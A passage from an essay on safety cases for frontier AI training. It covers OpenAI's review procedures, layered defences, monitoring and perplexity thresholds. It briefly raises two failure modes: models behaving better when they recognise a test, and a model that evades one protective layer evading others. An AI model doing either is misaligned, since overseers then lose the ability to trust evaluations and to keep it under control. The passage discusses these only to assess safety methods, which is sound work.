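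The combined strength of four moderate arguments depends on how independent they are. Suppose each piece of evidence is three times as likely to appear if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. Starting from even odds, four independent pieces raise the odds to 81 to 1 in favour of a sound model. If all four depend on the same mistaken assumption, the odds may be little better than the 3 to 1 that a single piece would give. One possible shared weakness is that models may behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations, and adds that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

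OpenAI claims less progress on its safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of ability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of the finished model.

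In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, 卜 describes a review in which someone from another team writes a dissenting report looking for flaws in the case, and the training team has to answer it. Any of the senior reviewers can then stop the run. If a new discovery might invalidate the case, the company is supposed to start a prepared plan for pausing the affected runs. These are sensible protections against overconfidence, but they can't replace a missing theory, because the dissenter doesn't have one either.

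By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by company staff, and another before public release. Reviewing a model throughout its development fits Feakins and colleagues' point that test flights alone don't show that an aircraft is safe. OpenAI also concedes that it can't yet fully rely on alignment, meaning the model itself behaving as intended. It therefore restricts what a model can reach during training, monitors what it does, and uses several layers of protection in case one fails.

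This is much closer to what Bloomfield and Rushby recommended. They had complained that none of the company or government frameworks they examined mentioned guards or layered defences. But layers multiply the protection only if they fail independently, and a model that can get around one layer may be unusually good at getting around the others. Developers would have to test the layers together to find out whether they fail independently.

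OpenAI has also proposed a way to decide when a company must prove that its safeguards are good enough. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wants thresholds based on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity is another way of writing the loss L:

perplexity = e^L.

Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.92 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.8, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.8 equally likely tokens. Gopher's 1.97 corresponds to 7.2. The proposal has the advantage of using one of the few quantities that developers can forecast before training. But a model's loss is a poor guide to when it will acquire a particular dangerous ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from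 step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published. A company could use a perplexity threshold to decide when to prepare a safety case, but the threshold would provide little of the evidence the case needs.

### A young science or the nature of the systems

Worden says the lack of a theory is not just a limitation of today's engineers. Bloomfield and Rushby write that a detailed understanding is difficult "currently", which leaves open the possibility that researchers will achieve one. OpenAI's remark about new complexity at each level of ability falls between these views, because it suggests that researchers might understand one generation of models and still be surprised by the next.

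Engineers can now measure the causes of some failures that once surprised them, such as the kind of brittleness that broke the tanker Schenectady. Researchers may find similar measurements for neural networks, since they have already found some for loss and learning rates.

Other difficulties would remain even with a much better science. Attackers can study a finished model and choose their inputs accordingly, and the harm from a message depends on what its readers do. These difficulties come largely from the way people use the models. If a company used the same model only to sort customers' letters into five categories, and a clerk read every letter afterwards, it could probably make a good safety case today from a large random sample of letters and an analysis of what happens when one is missorted. The case becomes difficult when the model can write anything to anyone and use tools.

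The disagreement about the network itself is partly empirical. Developers could publish forecasts of specific dangerous abilities before they train a model, with margins of error, and let outsiders check the results. Worden's claim that no useful theory is possible would look wrong if the forecasts were right for several generations of models, and more plausible if well-funded teams kept missing by wide margins. Nobody yet has such a record of forecasts for the abilities that a safety case has to rule out.
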